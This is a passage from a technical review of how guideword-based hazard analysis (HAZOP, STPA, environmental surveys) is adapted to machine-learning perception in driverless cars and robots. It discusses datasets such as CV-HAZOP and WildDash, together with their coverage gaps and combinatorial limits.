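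Combinations of deviations are probably one gap in the list. Each entry applies one guideword to one parameter, so a low sun, a wet road and a dirty windscreen fall under separate entries. Some entries do describe relations, such as a strong light outshining a weak one. But in entry 12, on several light sources in a regular pattern, the experts left the consequences open and noted that they depend on "combined param." With 383,214 possible pairs of deviations, they could hardly have written an entry for each. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) proposes using the full list of CV-HAZOP risks to measure how well test data covers a vision problem, but warns that systematic testing then leads to a combinatorial explosion.

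The list also depends on what the experts thought of. One of the rows marked "MISSING" applies "slower" to the spectrum of a light source. Street lamps that take several minutes to reach their normal colour after being switched on would seem to fit. A later user can see that this row is empty and fill it, but if the experts overlooked a whole parameter, there is no empty row to show it.

Other entries are too broad to help much. Entry 370 applies "more" to the complexity of an object and describes an object whose features make it hard to recognise, so the algorithm fails to recognise it correctly. Nearly any recognition failure would fit this description, so a tester would not know where to start looking for a suitable picture.

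In *ERCIM News*, Zendel and colleagues treat each well-defined hazard as an equivalence class, such as all images that contain glare, and use selected images to represent the class. That works only if an algorithm copes with all glare or none, the condition Hamlet and Taylor found so hard to establish. In the expanded version of the study, Zendel and colleagues concede that one example per hazard is enough only for a first demonstration. Ideally, they write, a dataset would increase each hazard step by step until the algorithm fails.

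### WildDash: from 947 entries to ten groups

In a 2017 follow-up paper, the same group compared five stereo datasets. According to Zendel, the datasets lacked many difficult situations that can occur in regular operation. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues then built their own dataset, described in *WildDash* (2018). They used the checklist to choose road scenes for semantic segmentation, a task in which an algorithm labels every pixel as, for example, road, car or sky.

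They removed most of the entries about time, because the algorithm takes only a single image as input, and reworded the rest to suit the task. Then they merged the remaining hazards into ten groups: blur, unusual road coverings, lens distortion, a visible engine bonnet, objects that hide one another, overexposure, underexposure, particles such as rain or fog, unusual-looking objects, and dirt or reflections on the windscreen.

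They would have preferred to test each hazard separately, but they did not have enough images. They also often could not tell from an image which hazard had caused an effect. A picture may be blurred, for instance, because the camera was moving or out of focus. The guidewords had helped the experts distinguish such causes, but merging the hazards discarded that distinction.

The images came from dashboard-camera videos that people around the world had posted on YouTube. The team selected about 1,800 frames and reduced them to a public set of 70 and a hidden benchmark of 141. They rated the severity of each of the ten hazards in each image as none, low or high. The benchmark also contains 15 images outside the task, including an aquarium and an upside-down street, to test whether an algorithm detects that it cannot give a reliable answer.

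The team measured performance by how well the predicted area for each label overlaps with the correct one, averaged over all labels and expressed here as a percentage. If *N*, *L* and *H* are the scores on images with no, low and high severity, the impact of a hazard is:

impact = 1 − min(*L*, *H*) / max(*N*, *L*)

The hazards' impact on one neural network ranged from 0.03 to 0.47. In the hazard group with the largest impact, the score fell from 32.2 without the hazard to 23.5 at low severity and 17.0 at high severity. The paper highlights overexposure and underexposure as damaging, while lens distortion had a milder effect.

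The smaller values are hard to interpret because the formula can never give a result below zero. In one group, the network scored 26.4 without the hazard, 32.1 at low severity and 30.4 at high severity. It did better with the hazard, yet the calculated impact is still 0.05. In four of the ten groups, the network scored higher on some of the images with the hazard than on those without it.

One reason may be that the images also differ in other ways, including their other hazards. Ten hazards with three severity levels each can combine in 3^10 = 59,049 ways, but the benchmark has 141 traffic images. The scores for different surroundings suggest that combinations matter. The network scored 19.6 in tunnels and 31.3 in cities. The paper attributes the low tunnel score to poor light together with uniform surfaces, and to the small number of tunnels in the training data. CV-HAZOP lists poor light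 and missing texture as separate entries.

WildDash was difficult for the models of its time. A network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset from German and Swiss cities, scored 63.8 on Cityscapes and 15.4 on WildDash. Visual hazards explain only part of this drop, because the WildDash images also came from unfamiliar countries and many different cameras.

*Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022) introduces the second version of the dataset, which contains more than 5,000 scenes. The dataset's creators also trained experimental classifiers to detect visual hazards, so that people have fewer video frames to search. Better classifiers could make it practical to mark every occurrence of a hazard, which Zendel and colleagues had considered too much work in their stereo study. According to Zendel, the WildDash website had over 2,100 registered users by April 2023.

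### Using the checklist to set requirements

A guideword such as "more" does not specify how much more, and a street scene has no design value for frost or blur. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use human vision as the standard in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. If a change to an image does not affect people's ability to recognise an object, it should not affect the system's either.

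They used CV-HAZOP to decide which kinds of change matter for safety. They first colour-coded the rows that did not apply, out of 1,470. The "MISSING" rows appear in this annotated copy. They then removed rows about the algorithm, the number of observers and time, because altering a single image cannot reproduce those deviations, which left 954 rows.

They then examined 50 image transformations, such as added noise or artificial frost, from a software library and an existing benchmark. For each one, they looked for an entry with a matching location, parameter and guideword. Defocus blur, for example, changes the focus of the observer, which is entry 1018. They found a match for 45 of the 50 and discarded 14 of these because their strength could not vary continuously. Several of the remaining 31 matched the same entry, so they kept one per entry, which left eight.

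The checklist gave them a reason to include each transformation, but the transformations covered fewer than 1% of the 954 entries. Testers who rely on ready-made software of this kind will miss most of the list, however carefully they choose from the software's transformations.

To find the limits of human vision, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people online. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and decided whether it showed a car. The researchers placed every altered image on a scale of visible change from 0 to 1 and looked for the point at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For frost on ordinary photographs, that point was 0.84. They then set two requirements for a model when changes are smaller than this. Its accuracy should not fall, and its answers should stay the same.

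None of the 13 models the researchers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Adding noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, only from 99.5% to 99.1%. The largest drop, from 99.4% to 91.3%, occurred when the researchers changed the contrast of small, low-resolution images. The requirements allow no decline at all, but whether a decline of 0.4 percentage points matters depends on what the system does with the answer.

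Hu and colleagues also applied one transformation at a time. A model could meet both requirements for all eight transformations and still fail when frost and poor contrast occur together, even if people could easily see the car.

### Newer models

Most of this work predates today's vision-language models, which process images and text together. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the full guideword exercise for them, but researchers still test the effects of individual image corruptions. In *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, Richards (2026) applied several kinds of corruption to road scenes and examined CLIP, an earlier model that rates how well an image matches a text. Richards used these ratings to score how hazardous each scene appeared.

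Most kinds of corruption made the model miss hazards, but covering part of the image caused false alarms. Some corruptions changed the hazard score considerably but the model's internal representation of the image only modestly, so a tester who looked only at the representation would have underestimated their effect.

Zendel and colleagues counted every wrong pixel the same in their stereo experiment. A HAZOP team would have to separate missed objects from false detections, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian and a car that brakes for no reason endanger different people and need different safeguards.

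## Worked analyses that move the guidewords off the raw input

Errors in a model's output, such as missed objects and false detections, come in far fewer kinds than deviations in an image. Several groups have therefore applied the guidewords to something with fewer possible deviations than the input, such as a car's internal representation of the road, the stages of building a model, or the steps of a robot's task.

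### Ten guidewords for a world model

In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) apply guidewords to the world model, the description of the surroundings that a car's perception software passes to the software that decides how to drive. The decision software has nothing to check this description against, so it relies on it and may choose an action that suits the described scene but not the real one. Molloy and McDermid call a significant difference between the world model and reality a "hazardous internal system state".

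They considered SHARD, the adaptation of HAZOP for software, but thought it suited only simple data such as single numbers. They returned to the standard guidewords, dropped "before" and "after", and added "intermittent".

| Guideword | Meaning for a perception system |
|---|---|
| No | It misses a relevant element of the scene |
| More | It identifies more elements than are relevant |
| Less | It identifies fewer elements than are relevant |
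| As well as | It identifies an element that is not there |
| Part of | It misses an element that is there |
| Other than | It gives an element the wrong class, such as "static object" for a pedestrian |
| Reverse | It gets a sign wrong, so someone walking away seems to approach |
| Early | It identifies an object sooner than necessary, which may trigger a needless response |
| Late | It identifies an object too late for safe behaviour |
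| Intermittent | It detects an element in some images but not others, or keeps changing its class |

"No" and "part of" mean almost the same here. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge the overlap and think the first five guidewords might become two with experience, false positive and false negative. They would perhaps keep "more" and "less" for cases where the software miscounts objects of the same kind.

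### One parameter of adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. In the York example, a radar supplies four parameters: the relative velocity and distance of the vehicle ahead, and the car's own velocity and acceleration. Molloy and McDermid apply five guidewords to each parameter and consider every deviation on a motorway, on an A road (a British main road) and in town. The table gives the consequences of the deviations in relative velocity, with "same" replacing the original ditto marks.

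| Guideword | Motorway | A road | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Another vehicle cuts into the gap | Traffic builds up behind and drivers overtake in frustration | Traffic builds up behind |
| Less | The car gets too close to the vehicle ahead | Same | Same |
| Not | Cruise control does not work, possible collision | Same | Same |
| Intermittent | Erratic driving confuses other drivers, possible collision | Same | Same |
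| Reverse | Erratic driving confuses other drivers, possible collision | Same | Same |

Eight of the 15 cells are ditto marks, and the last two rows are identical. Across all four parameters, 32 of the 60 cells are ditto marks, and the whole table contains only seven different consequences.

The causes repeat even more, as all 20 deviations share the same three: a malfunctioning radar, a wrong interpretation of its data, and a value out of range. Some rows add "environmental factors" or a conflict with the car's internal data.

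A single broken radar could therefore corrupt all four parameters at once. With five guidewords for each parameter, there are 150 possible pairs of deviations in different parameters, and the table covers none of them. The plant engineers' rule about double jeopardy would not justify leaving them out, because it applies only to unrelated events.

The type of road matters more in the York tables for lane centring, which relies on a camera. These tables contain 26 deviations and 78 consequence entries, 31 of them ditto marks. A car that mistakes something else for the road may end up on the hard shoulder on a motorway, or in a cycle lane or on the pavement in town. A team that dropped the road types because they added little to the cruise control table would have missed this difference.

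Repetitive tables also make mistakes hard to spot. In the tables for automatic emergency braking, one row lists early braking and driver frustration as the result of overestimating the distance to the vehicle ahead. A later table correctly lists the same overestimate as a cause of late braking and collision. The wrong row follows the pattern of the rows for relative velocity, so someone probably copied it from them. The tables for collision warnings contain the same contradiction.

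Other rows lead to useful requirements. Applying "reverse" to distance places the lead vehicle behind the radar, where a forward-facing sensor could not detect it. Molloy and McDermid conclude that the system should reject impossible readings. They mention a medical device that caused two deaths, partly because it failed to respond to such values.

### How the York method limits the table

Molloy and McDermid recognise the risk of "combinatorial explosion". To keep the analysis manageable, they suggest choosing a suitable level at which to model the system's functions and noting when a guideword produces the same results as an earlier one. For example, "less" may not add anything after "no".

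In their own example, they analyse functions such as measuring relative velocity without modelling a specific sensor or algorithm in detail. They leave out five of their ten guidewords for each cruise control parameter, and the tables do not include the reasons. One of the five is "late", although a delayed speed reading would seem to matter on a motorway. Plant teams that record every deviation they discuss, including the ones they dismiss, avoid this uncertainty.

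For larger systems, Molloy and McDermid hope the industry can share analyses of standard capabilities. Aircraft engineers already keep lists of known hazards and extend them for new designs, such as the steerable landing gear of the Airbus A380. Sharing would spread the work across manufacturers. But Molloy and McDermid also want to add a column for operating modes, because the same error has different effects when a car pulls away and when it holds its speed. Two modes would double the 60 cruise control cells to 120.

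They analyse each type of sensor separately because each can fail in its own way. They warn that these systems may have many common mode failures, in which one cause affects several parts, but leave these to future work. Their method therefore does not yet deal with the joint deviations of fused sensors.

### An underwater vehicle in three levels

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) presents HILLS, a method that splits a system into three levels and applies guidewords to each level separately, instead of moving them to the system's output. The example, a system with eleven nodes, is an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and YOLO, a widely used object detector.

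| Level | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Whole system | User, hardware components, data transmission |
| Development and use of the model | Data collection, labelling, data preprocessing, hyperparameter setting, model deployment, localisation |
| Inside the model | Feature extraction, object detection |

Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate. For the two levels that concern the model, Qi and colleagues redefine some old guidewords ("less" means less data) and add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" and "perturbed". "Incapable" refers to data that nobody can label, and "perturbed" to data that an attacker has altered.

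At the level of the whole system, "no action" can occur when the camera stops sending data. The vehicle then drifts in the current, and an acoustic guidance system could serve as a backup. During development, "wrong label" means a person has mislabelled an image, which lowers the model's accuracy. Inside the model, "wrong extracting" leads to "wrong outputs", and one possible cause is an unsuitable kernel size, the size of the image patch that a layer processes at a time.

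Guidewords fit the development process well because people can state what its steps are meant to do. A label should match its picture, so everyone can agree on what a wrong label is. But engineers do not usually specify which features a layer should extract, because the network learns them from data. The deviation "wrong extracting" therefore adds little to the observation that the final answer is wrong.

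The inner nodes are also broad. Qi and colleagues treat each layer as a node only in models with up to five layers, and group the layers of larger models into blocks. Their sample table for this level lists design choices as causes, such as too few layers or too high a learning rate. Engineers can use such a table to decide what to check in the network, but not to determine whether murky water or weed on the dock will make it fail.

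The three levels keep each table short, but someone still has to find the connections between them. If each of the eleven nodes had five deviations, the tables would contain 55 rows in total, but there would be 900 pairs of deviations from different levels. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching guidewords, so that "no localisation" at one level might be connected with "no action" at another. They concede that experts choose guidewords subjectively, and that matching works only if the experts happen to choose the same ones.

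Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of one event depends on others. They use only illustrative probabilities in their example and do not yet know how best to apply such a network in practice.

They also allow a team to skip the inside of the model if the team has already found and mitigated every hazard at the higher levels. This could save a lot of work, but the team cannot know that it has found every hazard.

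### Robot tasks instead of sensor data

HAZOP-UML, the method behind the robot counts given earlier, takes its parameters from diagrams of the robot's tasks and of the messages between robot and user. Guiochet limits the number of deviations this way, leaving out the sensor data. The analysts made safety recommendations for 394 of the 1,694 deviations they considered for the factory robot arm, 157 of 993 for the walking aid, and 86 of 2,520 for the robot that carries parts.

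The walking aid shows why skipping repetitive rows can be risky. In the analysis of tasks and messages, the hazard of the robot making the patient lose balance and fall came up 88 times, while the hazard of the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an intervention came up only once. An analyst who had stopped when the results became repetitive might have missed the second hazard. Molloy and McDermid's advice to note repeated results is safe if the analyst has tried the guideword, but less so if the analyst only expects a repeat.

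Guiochet's team also applied guidewords to a diagram of the walking aid's internal states. This added 215 deviations but no new hazards, although 161 of the deviations led to recommendations. A deviation that leads to a known hazard can still reveal a new way for it to arise.

Guiochet compared the results for the walking aid with those of an earlier type of analysis, a workshop between a safety analyst and robotics experts. HAZOP-UML found all the workshop's hazards and several more. Of the 16 hazards in the final table, six have an entry for the workshop. This suggests analysts can find more hazards with a restricted set of parameters than through open discussion. The evidence would be stronger if the analyst had not known the workshop's results, and the comparison cannot reveal hazards that both methods missed.

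The guidewords apply only to what the diagrams contain. In the factory project, the analyst did not use "less often" because the diagrams did not specify how often the robot should send a message. The diagrams also left out the surroundings, which is a serious omission for a robot that relies on cameras. Guiochet points out that the same task could have different deviations and consequences in good or poor light, and considers this an open problem.

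### What the developers' own case studies can show

The people who devised these three methods also ran the case studies. Molloy and McDermid analysed part of one road vehicle, and Qi and colleagues analysed the perception system of one underwater vehicle. Guiochet covered three robots, but his own laboratory trained the analysts.

Such studies can show that an analysis is feasible, how long it takes and what kinds of results it produces. They can show how many hazards it misses only if someone has an independent list to compare it with. They also do not show whether a team without the inventors' help would produce similar tables.

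Molloy and McDermid expect some readers to object that their problems are obvious and that competent designers would catch them anyway. They reply that such problems reach vehicles on the road. This shows that designers overlook the problems, but not that the tables would have helped. A better test would be to give two groups the same system with known faults, and give guidewords to only one group.

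### Similar analyses from 2026

More recent studies also start from a system's functions instead of its raw input. Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, examined driverless delivery vans that move around a depot with the help of sensors installed there. They applied four guidewords ("loss of function", "more than intended", "less than intended" and "intermittent") to each functional requirement and identified eight hazards, all with the outcome "collision with pedestrian". The causes include lost braking and infrastructure that is "blind to obstacles", but the list does not include what might blind it.

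The study also shows a problem with taking requirements as the design intent. A van must stop if it loses contact with the infrastructure for more than three seconds. Pandey and colleagues justify this limit by calculating that a van at 15 miles per hour travels 10 metres, the range of its own sensors, in that time, but it actually travels about 20 metres. The guidewords prompt analysts to ask how a van might violate the requirement, so they can easily overlook that the requirement itself is wrong.

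*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) starts from five known weaknesses of neural networks instead of guidewords: poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. It derives one safety hazard from each. For poor generalisation, the hazard is a collision caused by the car failing to detect an object in "unseen conditions", without specifying which conditions to test.

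The separate analysis of attacks is more specific. In one scenario, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network treat the road as empty. Analysts considering an attacker have to imagine what that person would do to the input, so they are more likely to name a concrete cause.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers SimLingo, a driving model that combines vision, language and action. Its analysis also starts with a list of functions and identifies how each could malfunction. If a model goes straight from images to driving actions, engineers may have no separate world model to apply the York guidewords to.

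A list of functions may not stay short either. *ARGOS* (2026) argues that analysing a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", fails for robots that follow open-ended instructions, because the user's words determine what the robot does. Lifting a cushion and lifting a pan of hot oil are the same function, but they need different safeguards. Analysts who tried to list every object and instruction would face the same explosion of possible inputs, this time in the text the robot receives.

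### From a missed pedestrian back to the image

A row such as "pedestrian missed" covers every image in which a pedestrian is present but absent from the world model, including images that nobody thought of in advance. Molloy and McDermid give the example of a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. A team could plan for false traffic lights without thinking of the moon, for instance by requiring the car to check detected lights against a map.

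Applying guidewords to a model's output instead of its input saves work only if the output is simpler. An object detector reduces an enormous number of possible images to a short list of objects. But a language model that answers in 100 tokens has as many possible outputs as there are texts of that length. Engineers would first have to reduce its answers to a few properties, such as whether it grants or refuses a request.

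Knowing that the system may miss a pedestrian is also not enough to prevent the error. To choose test images or collect more training data, engineers need to know whether the problem is rain, dark clothing or an unusual pose. The York tables for lane centring summarise causes like these as "environmental factors" and "incorrect interpretation of camera data". Many of the 947 entries in CV-HAZOP would fit under one of these two phrases.

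The same gap makes it difficult to estimate how often a failure will occur. If the conditions *c* do not overlap and together cover all driving, the probability of missing a pedestrian who is present is:

P(miss) = Σ P(*c*) × P(miss | *c*)

Here P(*c*) is the share of pedestrian encounters that occur under condition *c*, and P(miss | *c*) is the chance of a miss under that condition, but a table of outputs doesn't include either number.

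Looking for causes makes the analysis much longer. Hawkins, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance from the University of York, cites an American study of a lane-centring system. The study applied seven guidewords to 24 functions, which gave 168 pairings and 113 hazardous malfunctions. It also used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which traces how a system comes to issue unsafe control commands, and found more than 1,000 causal factors. The two methods count different things, but the gap between the totals suggests how much work can remain after the malfunctions are listed in a short table.

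Analysts can limit this work by starting with the most dangerous output errors and looking only for their causes, much as SHARD works backwards from a system's outputs. To explain a missed pedestrian, however, they would still need a list of the weather, lighting, clothing and other conditions the car might encounter.

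## Lists and ontologies of the operating environment

A robot's camera can record more images of a café than anyone could list, but the café contains a limited number of kinds of things, such as tables, customers, dogs and spilt drinks. Several groups have therefore proposed listing what is in the environment instead of what could be in the input. Analysts can then apply guidewords to the items on the list, or look for items that could trigger a failure.

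### Encounters outside a robot's mission

Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory arrived at this idea while analysing a robot waiter, as Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues report in *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (2014). The waiter had to take an order, fetch the drink from the bar and bring it to the customer. In six sessions between April and June 2011, the team applied the SHARD guidewords to some of these tasks.

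The guidewords helped the team identify many internal errors, such as an arm that drives into the bar table or a gripper that lets a cup slip. But the team kept returning to what else might be in the room, which the guidewords did not cover. A robot that crosses a café too fast may knock over a chair or hit a child, and the team could not judge how serious the error was without knowing which.

Dogramadzi and colleagues call the jobs a robot exists to do its mission tasks. Everything else it must handle to stay operational and avoid causing harm is a non-mission task. A robot waiter, for example, has to cope with a hole in the floor, a guide dog, and children who aren't ordering drinks. Driverless trains largely avoid this problem because their operators keep other things off the track. For robots in open environments, Dogramadzi and colleagues expect non-mission tasks to make up most of the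 work. They criticise Guiochet and others' earlier hazard analysis of a robotic walking aid for recording no hazards from things unrelated to the robot's task.

### Categories as guidewords

Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA) uses a classification of the surroundings as its guidewords. The examples in the table come from a study of a care home.

| Group | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
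| Environmental features | Terrain areas, terrain surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, other features | Corridors, polished tiles, full-height mirrors, humidity |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point, linear and surface obstacles; volumetric obstacles that are immovable, movable or moving | A noisy vacuum cleaner, a cable, spilt water, a trolley |
| Agents | Automatic machines, autonomous systems, animals, humans | Cleaning robots, guide dogs, visitors |

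Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that most of these splits leave nothing out. Anything in the environment is either part of the background or an object. An object either moves with a purpose, which makes it an agent, or it does not. Its shape has zero, one, two or three dimensions. The first four categories of background features do not cover everything, so the researchers added a fifth, "other features", for the rest. They concede that this category gives analysts no positive guidance, but hope it will remind them to look for exceptions.

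The analysts have to supply the specific items from their knowledge of the environment. For each item, they describe how the robot should normally interact with it and then consider how that interaction could go wrong. In a worksheet for a search-and-rescue robot, the item is a burning room, which the robot should approach. "Failure to interact" means the robot does not find the fire, "too little interaction" means it stays too far away, and "too much interaction" means it drives into the flames.

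These prompts work because the analysts have a design intent again, such as how close the robot should get to a fire. The table has 15 categories, so three prompts per category would give only 45 pairings. The work grows with the number of items the analysts put in each category.

### The Bristol trials

At a workshop in September 2011, four people who had not helped develop ESHA applied it to the robot waiter for less than two hours. They found numerous hazards, such as water or broken glass on the floor, which could make the robot slip and fall or lose track of its position. But they needed help from the developers and left out the column for details of each failure. Dogramadzi and colleagues also describe one session as a little chaotic, because the instructions did not make clear that people should finish one row before starting the next.

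A second trial covered the search-and-rescue robot. Its worksheet lists exposed electrical cables, cracks in the floor and vertical drops as hazards. The safeguards listed range from sensors to an explosive bolt that anchors the robot. None of the researchers or their supervisors had enough experience of rescue work to judge whether the list of hazards was adequate.

The most extensive trial was a 2012 master's project on a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The student's list includes salty air near the coast, things falling off tables, and children who play with the robot. However, the student drew up the list by brainstorming instead of surveying a care home, and analysed only some of the items.

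The categories in the list also overlap in practice. Water on the floor appears as both an ambient condition and a surface obstacle, and clutter on the floor is both a surface and a volumetric obstacle. In *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021) want categories that do not overlap, so that analysts do not have to consider combinations of types.

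The trials suggest that people with little training in safety analysis can use the categories to think of hazards. They do not show how many hazards people miss, because nobody compared the results with an independent list. Dogramadzi and colleagues planned a full analysis to test whether the method is comprehensive. Seven years later, Harper and Caleb-Solly still described its applications as small or partial, and the positive feedback as anecdotal and mostly from researchers and students.

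Even a good classification may leave too much work for people. Dogramadzi and colleagues consider ESHA suitable for simple robots with a few tasks in predictable places. They expect a manual search to become prohibitively laborious as tasks and places multiply, and suggest that advanced robots should identify new features of their environment while operating.

### Six layers for a street

Road engineers have a more specific classification, the six-layer model. It originated in PEGASUS, a German research project on automated driving. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020) extends it from motorways to towns by adding roadside structures, more kinds of moving objects and the states of traffic lights. The examples in the table come from *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler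 and colleagues, 2023).

| Layer | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network and traffic guidance | Road markings, traffic signs |
| 2 | Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, street lamps |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks signs, covered markings |
| 4 | Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Light, rain, road weather |
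| 6 | Digital information | Traffic-light states, radio messages to vehicles |

*Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) builds an ontology of urban traffic with the layers as its top level. For hazard analysis, its main advantage over a plain checklist is that it includes relations. A checklist can include both "parked van" and "pedestrian", but an ontology can also record that a van may hide a pedestrian from a camera.

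Engineers do not always assign things to the same layers. In *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, Conrad and Schildbach (2024) put traffic signs in layer 2 and weather in layer 4, while Expósito Jiménez and colleagues put them in layers 1 and 5. Conrad and Schildbach also include road surface friction in layer 1, but the table above lists "road weather" in layer 5. A team that combined the two lists could enter a wet road twice. If different people were responsible for each layer, each might also assume that someone else had covered it.

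### Using the operational design domain to shorten the list

A developer can shorten the list by narrowing the operational design domain. The international standard ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy for describing such domains. Like the earlier British specification PAS 1883, it divides operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, such as other traffic.

Conrad and Schildbach use a different taxonomy, from an American government report, for software that plans a car's path on German motorways. Their operational design domain has only nine entries. It covers temperatures from −20 to 50 °C, winds below force 8, speeds up to 130 km/h and friction coefficients from 0.15 to 1.2. It includes other vehicles only if they drive forwards, and it excludes pedestrians and cyclists.

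None of the nine entries covers rain, fog or sunlight. This is defensible for planning software, because Conrad and Schildbach assume the planner receives a complete list of the objects around the car. A team analysing the car's cameras would need to add all three.

Excluding pedestrians from an operational design domain does not keep them off the motorway, since drivers get out of their cars after a breakdown. A HAZOP team should treat "no pedestrians" as a design intent and apply the guideword "as well as" to it, instead of dropping pedestrians from the analysis. The team can then ask whether the car would notice the person and what it would do. Conrad and Schildbach's planner can at least receive "pedestrian" as a class of object, although their operational design domain contains no pedestrians.

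### Disturbances derived from physics

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) bases its safety evaluation framework on the driving task instead of the scenery. JAMA divides the task into perception, judgement and control, and looks for disturbances to each. Perception disturbances impair sensor measurements, traffic disturbances come from the behaviour of other road users, and vehicle disturbances, such as gusts of wind, affect how the car moves. ISO 34502, the international standard on scenario-based safety evaluation, uses a similar division.

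For perception, engineers start from the physical principle behind each sensor. A camera measures light, so a disturbance has to change the light before it reaches the sensor chip, or change how the chip responds. A radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. An echo can be too weak, arrive by an indirect path or come from another car's radar. Zendel and colleagues chose the locations in CV-HAZOP in the same way, by following the path of light.

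This approach keeps the list short because many causes have the same physical effect. Fog, spray and a dirty lens all reduce contrast, so a team can discuss low contrast once and record the three causes beneath it. The list also depends less on the team's memory of road conditions, because the team can use the physics of the sensor to identify possible effects that nobody has yet seen.

Physics can help engineers list the ways a sensor can mismeasure a scene, but not the ways a model can misinterpret a correct measurement. For example, a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the back of a bus reflects light normally, and the camera records it correctly. The detector may still report a person, because it learned from examples what a person looks like. Engineers need another source to list the patterns that mislead the detector.

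### A wet road, low sun and a pedestrian

Expósito Jiménez and colleagues join an ontology to triggering conditions in software for testing automated cars. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The ontology contains measurable parameters with units, such as visibility in metres.
2. Engineers define each possible triggering condition as one or more limits on these parameters. In the simplest version, heavy snow means a visibility of at most 500 metres.
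3. The software adds these limits to a test scenario.
4. Engineers compare the car's performance with and without the condition. If it gets worse in a relevant way, they stop calling the triggering condition "potential".

The same procedure can combine a wet road, low sun and a pedestrian who steps into the road. The table adds guidewords to the parameters, and its numbers are assumptions for illustration. The car travels at 50 km/h and normally takes half a second to detect a pedestrian and start braking.

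| Item | Layer | Parameter and guideword | Assumed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4 | "Less" distance to the car | The car has 35 metres to stop |
| Low sun | 5 | "Less" height above the horizon, straight ahead | Glare delays detection by one second |
| Wet road | 5 | "Less" friction | The friction coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.5 |

If *v* is the speed, *t* the time before braking, *μ* the friction coefficient and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, the stopping distance is:

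*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *μ* × *g*)

| Conditions | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, no glare | 19 m | Stops in time |
| Wet road, no glare | 27 m | Stops in time |
| Dry road, glare | 33 m | Stops in time |
| Wet road and glare | 40 m | Hits the pedestrian |

A team that considered the wet road and the low sun separately would find neither dangerous. The ontology makes the combination easier to find because both affect the stopping distance. It does not determine which of its many combinations a team should examine.

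The calculation also leaves out the interaction between the sun and the wet road. The road reflects sunlight into the camera from below, adding to the glare from the sky, so the delay may be longer than one second. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues describe heavy snow at night as two independent conditions. Where both limit the same parameter, such as the amount of light, the stricter limit applies. That rule doesn't account for the reflection, because the sun and the water change different parameters. Someone has to add to the ontology that wet surfaces reflect light, or use a simulator that calculates the reflection.

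### Working backwards through the control system

Graubohm, Loba and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig start from the accident and look for its triggers. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2023), they apply STPA to a driverless car that comes too close to a pedestrian. They model the car as sensors, controllers and actuators, then apply guidewords to the commands that pass between them. A braking command, for example, may be missing, wrong, too early, too late, too long or too short.

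| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Hazard: too little distance to a pedestrian | 1 |
| Dangerous behaviours: failing to stop, or leaving the lane towards the pedestrian | 2 |
| Unsafe commands | 14, of which 12 analysed |
| Scenarios that lead from an unsafe command to harm | 103 |
| Scenarios that a triggering condition could set off | 55 |
| Triggering conditions | 18 |

The two omitted commands involve mistakes by a remote human operator. The 48 discarded scenarios mainly involve faults in hardware or communication, which a different standard covers.

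The 18 conditions include low sun and a road wet from rain. In one chain of causes, low sun dazzles a sensor that is not robust enough against glare, the perception software supplies wrong information, and the car reacts too late to a person in its path. Some conditions could set off more than 40 of the 55 scenarios, and some scenarios have up to 14 possible triggers.

The guidewords led the analysts to ask what could make the perception software fail, but did not identify low sun as a possible cause. Graubohm and colleagues chose 18 conditions to cover the main types. They used broader entries, such as "rainfall", than ISO 21448, which distinguishes rain, sleet, snowfall, lying snow, hail and fog, among others. A more detailed list would therefore contain more than 18 conditions for the same car and hazard.

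Other researchers have criticised STPA for giving so little guidance at this stage that analysts brainstorm at random. Graubohm and colleagues reply that their search is targeted, because each trigger has to explain a specific failure, and that it depends less on individual experience than free brainstorming does. Their example supports the first claim but is weaker evidence for the second, because they did not compare their 18 conditions with those from a brainstorming session.

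Graubohm and colleagues acknowledge that if analysts overlook one dangerous behaviour, they also miss every scenario that would have followed from it. They leave open how to check that an analysis is thorough and whether the method would work for a larger system. They see clear advantages in linking the method to a model of the operational design domain, but warn that more detailed scenarios would make the analysis harder for people to carry out efficiently.

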